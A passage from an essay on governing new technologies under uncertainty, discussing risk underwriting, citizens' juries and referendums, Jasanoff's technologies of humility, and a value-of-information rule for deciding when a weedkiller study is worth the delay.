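and doubles the total. An analyst who relied only on past events would have counted it as zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, meaning the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can.

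Detailed stories can also mislead, because added detail makes them feel more believable but less probable. If a catastrophe needs five steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of happening, but a vivid account of all five may sound likely. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, should help. They also argue that the procedure can temper excessive pessimism, because it makes people put a probability on a frightening story.

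The procedure covers only losses. A fair comparison would also need equally detailed stories about how the technology might do good, with the same underwriters estimating the benefits. Nobody has shown that the method improves decisions about AI. The terrorism exercise shows that insurers will produce figures when the government requires them to, but no attack like the one in Atlanta has tested the accuracy of those figures.

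### Public deliberation

Underwriters can estimate what a harm would cost, but they have no special authority to say which harms people should accept. Citizens' juries and similar panels are meant to help decide this. Organisers usually choose a small group of ordinary people, experts brief them and answer their questions, and the group writes recommendations.

These recommendations have seldom had much effect. In 2008 six groups in different parts of the United States discussed using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. They supported the research, provided that someone trustworthy supervised it. Lin found that their reports had no clear audience and little apparent influence on policy. The discussion also came late, since by August 2009 more than a thousand consumer products already used nanotechnology. Denmark had done better in 1987. Its citizens' conference met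 while parliament was still deciding what to fund in its first biotechnology research programme, and parliament then decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals.

Lin suggests holding non-binding national referendums on new technologies alongside presidential elections. Citizens' juries would study the issue first, and voters would choose among several answers. Lin says legislatures often follow such votes, though the people who take part tend to be older, richer and better educated than the average citizen.

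Public pressure has changed decisions more clearly when officials did not organise it. In 1998 an American seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, the campaign group RAFI named the technique "Terminator", after the film, and won allies including the Rockefeller Foundation. Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff reads this as a popular technology assessment that filled a gap left by official ones. It was rather one-sided, because sterile seed could also have helped to stop engineered genes from spreading, a benefit that did not suit the campaign.

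Jasanoff does not think participation is enough by itself. People may lack the knowledge or money to take part, and officials may invite them only when no alternatives remain. Opponents of a regulation can also use openness to obstruct it. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added to a spending bill a last-minute clause that gave the public access to data from federally funded research. He wanted the data behind a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency had used to justify a strict new standard. Outsiders checking a study can find real mistakes, but they can also delay a rule by disputing every detail. Jasanoff says that participation organised around her four questions "promises" to avoid both hardened positions and endless dispute, but she gives no example in which it has done so.

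One contributor to *Making Space for Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) had helped to draft a framework for assessing new technologies more broadly. She argued that such frameworks will have no impact until there are independent bodies "with teeth", meaning the power to constrain or enable a technology. That power would make the choice of members more important. Lin answers the objection that citizens' panels are unelected by pointing out that they only advise, so a panel that could stop a product would need a different defence.

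Goñi makes the more basic objection that Jasanoff, in *The Ethics of Invention*, mostly treats citizens as people with extra evidence, when they may also want to protest, make a demand or a promise, or say that a factory is ugly. He thinks technologies of humility are a good start and asks for "technologies of democracy", meaning ways of holding discussions that give people a fair hearing and lead to opinions they are committed to.

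The criticism fits the passages he quotes from the book better than it fits Jasanoff's earlier article, where she describes the citizen as an "active, imaginative agent" as well as a source of knowledge. But it does identify a problem that none of the calculations can solve. If a farm worker says "I refuse to be sprayed", an official has to decide whether the worker has a right to refuse and, if so, whether any benefit to other people is large enough to override that right. The worker isn't offering a probability, so the official can't answer by adjusting the expected harm from 60 to 65.

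### When to stop asking

An official could apply all of these methods and keep finding new questions. Humility gives no reason to stop, because there is always something more that nobody knows. The value of waiting does give one. Suppose a further year's study of the weedkiller has a probability c of settling whether it is harmful. If the study succeeds, the expected result is 77.6. If it fails and the company sells the product anyway, the result is 20. Selling now gives 30, so the study is worth the delay only if

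77.6c + 20(1 − c) > 30

which is true when c is above about 17 per cent. If the toxicologists think they have a one in three chance of an answer, the official should wait. If they have already tried the best methods and have one chance in twenty, another year of research would be a waste.

The rule needs a list of possible harms and a rough probability for each, so it works least well when some harms are unknown. Nobody can say how likely a study is to find a danger that nobody has thought of. An official can still set a deadline and decide beforehand what happens if the evidence has not arrived by then. For the weedkiller, the official might grant a three-year licence for one region. The licence would lapse unless the company proved the benefit as well as the safety, by showing that yields rose and the bees survived. The deadline should come before farmers have sold their weeding machines,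 or they will join the company in asking for an extension.
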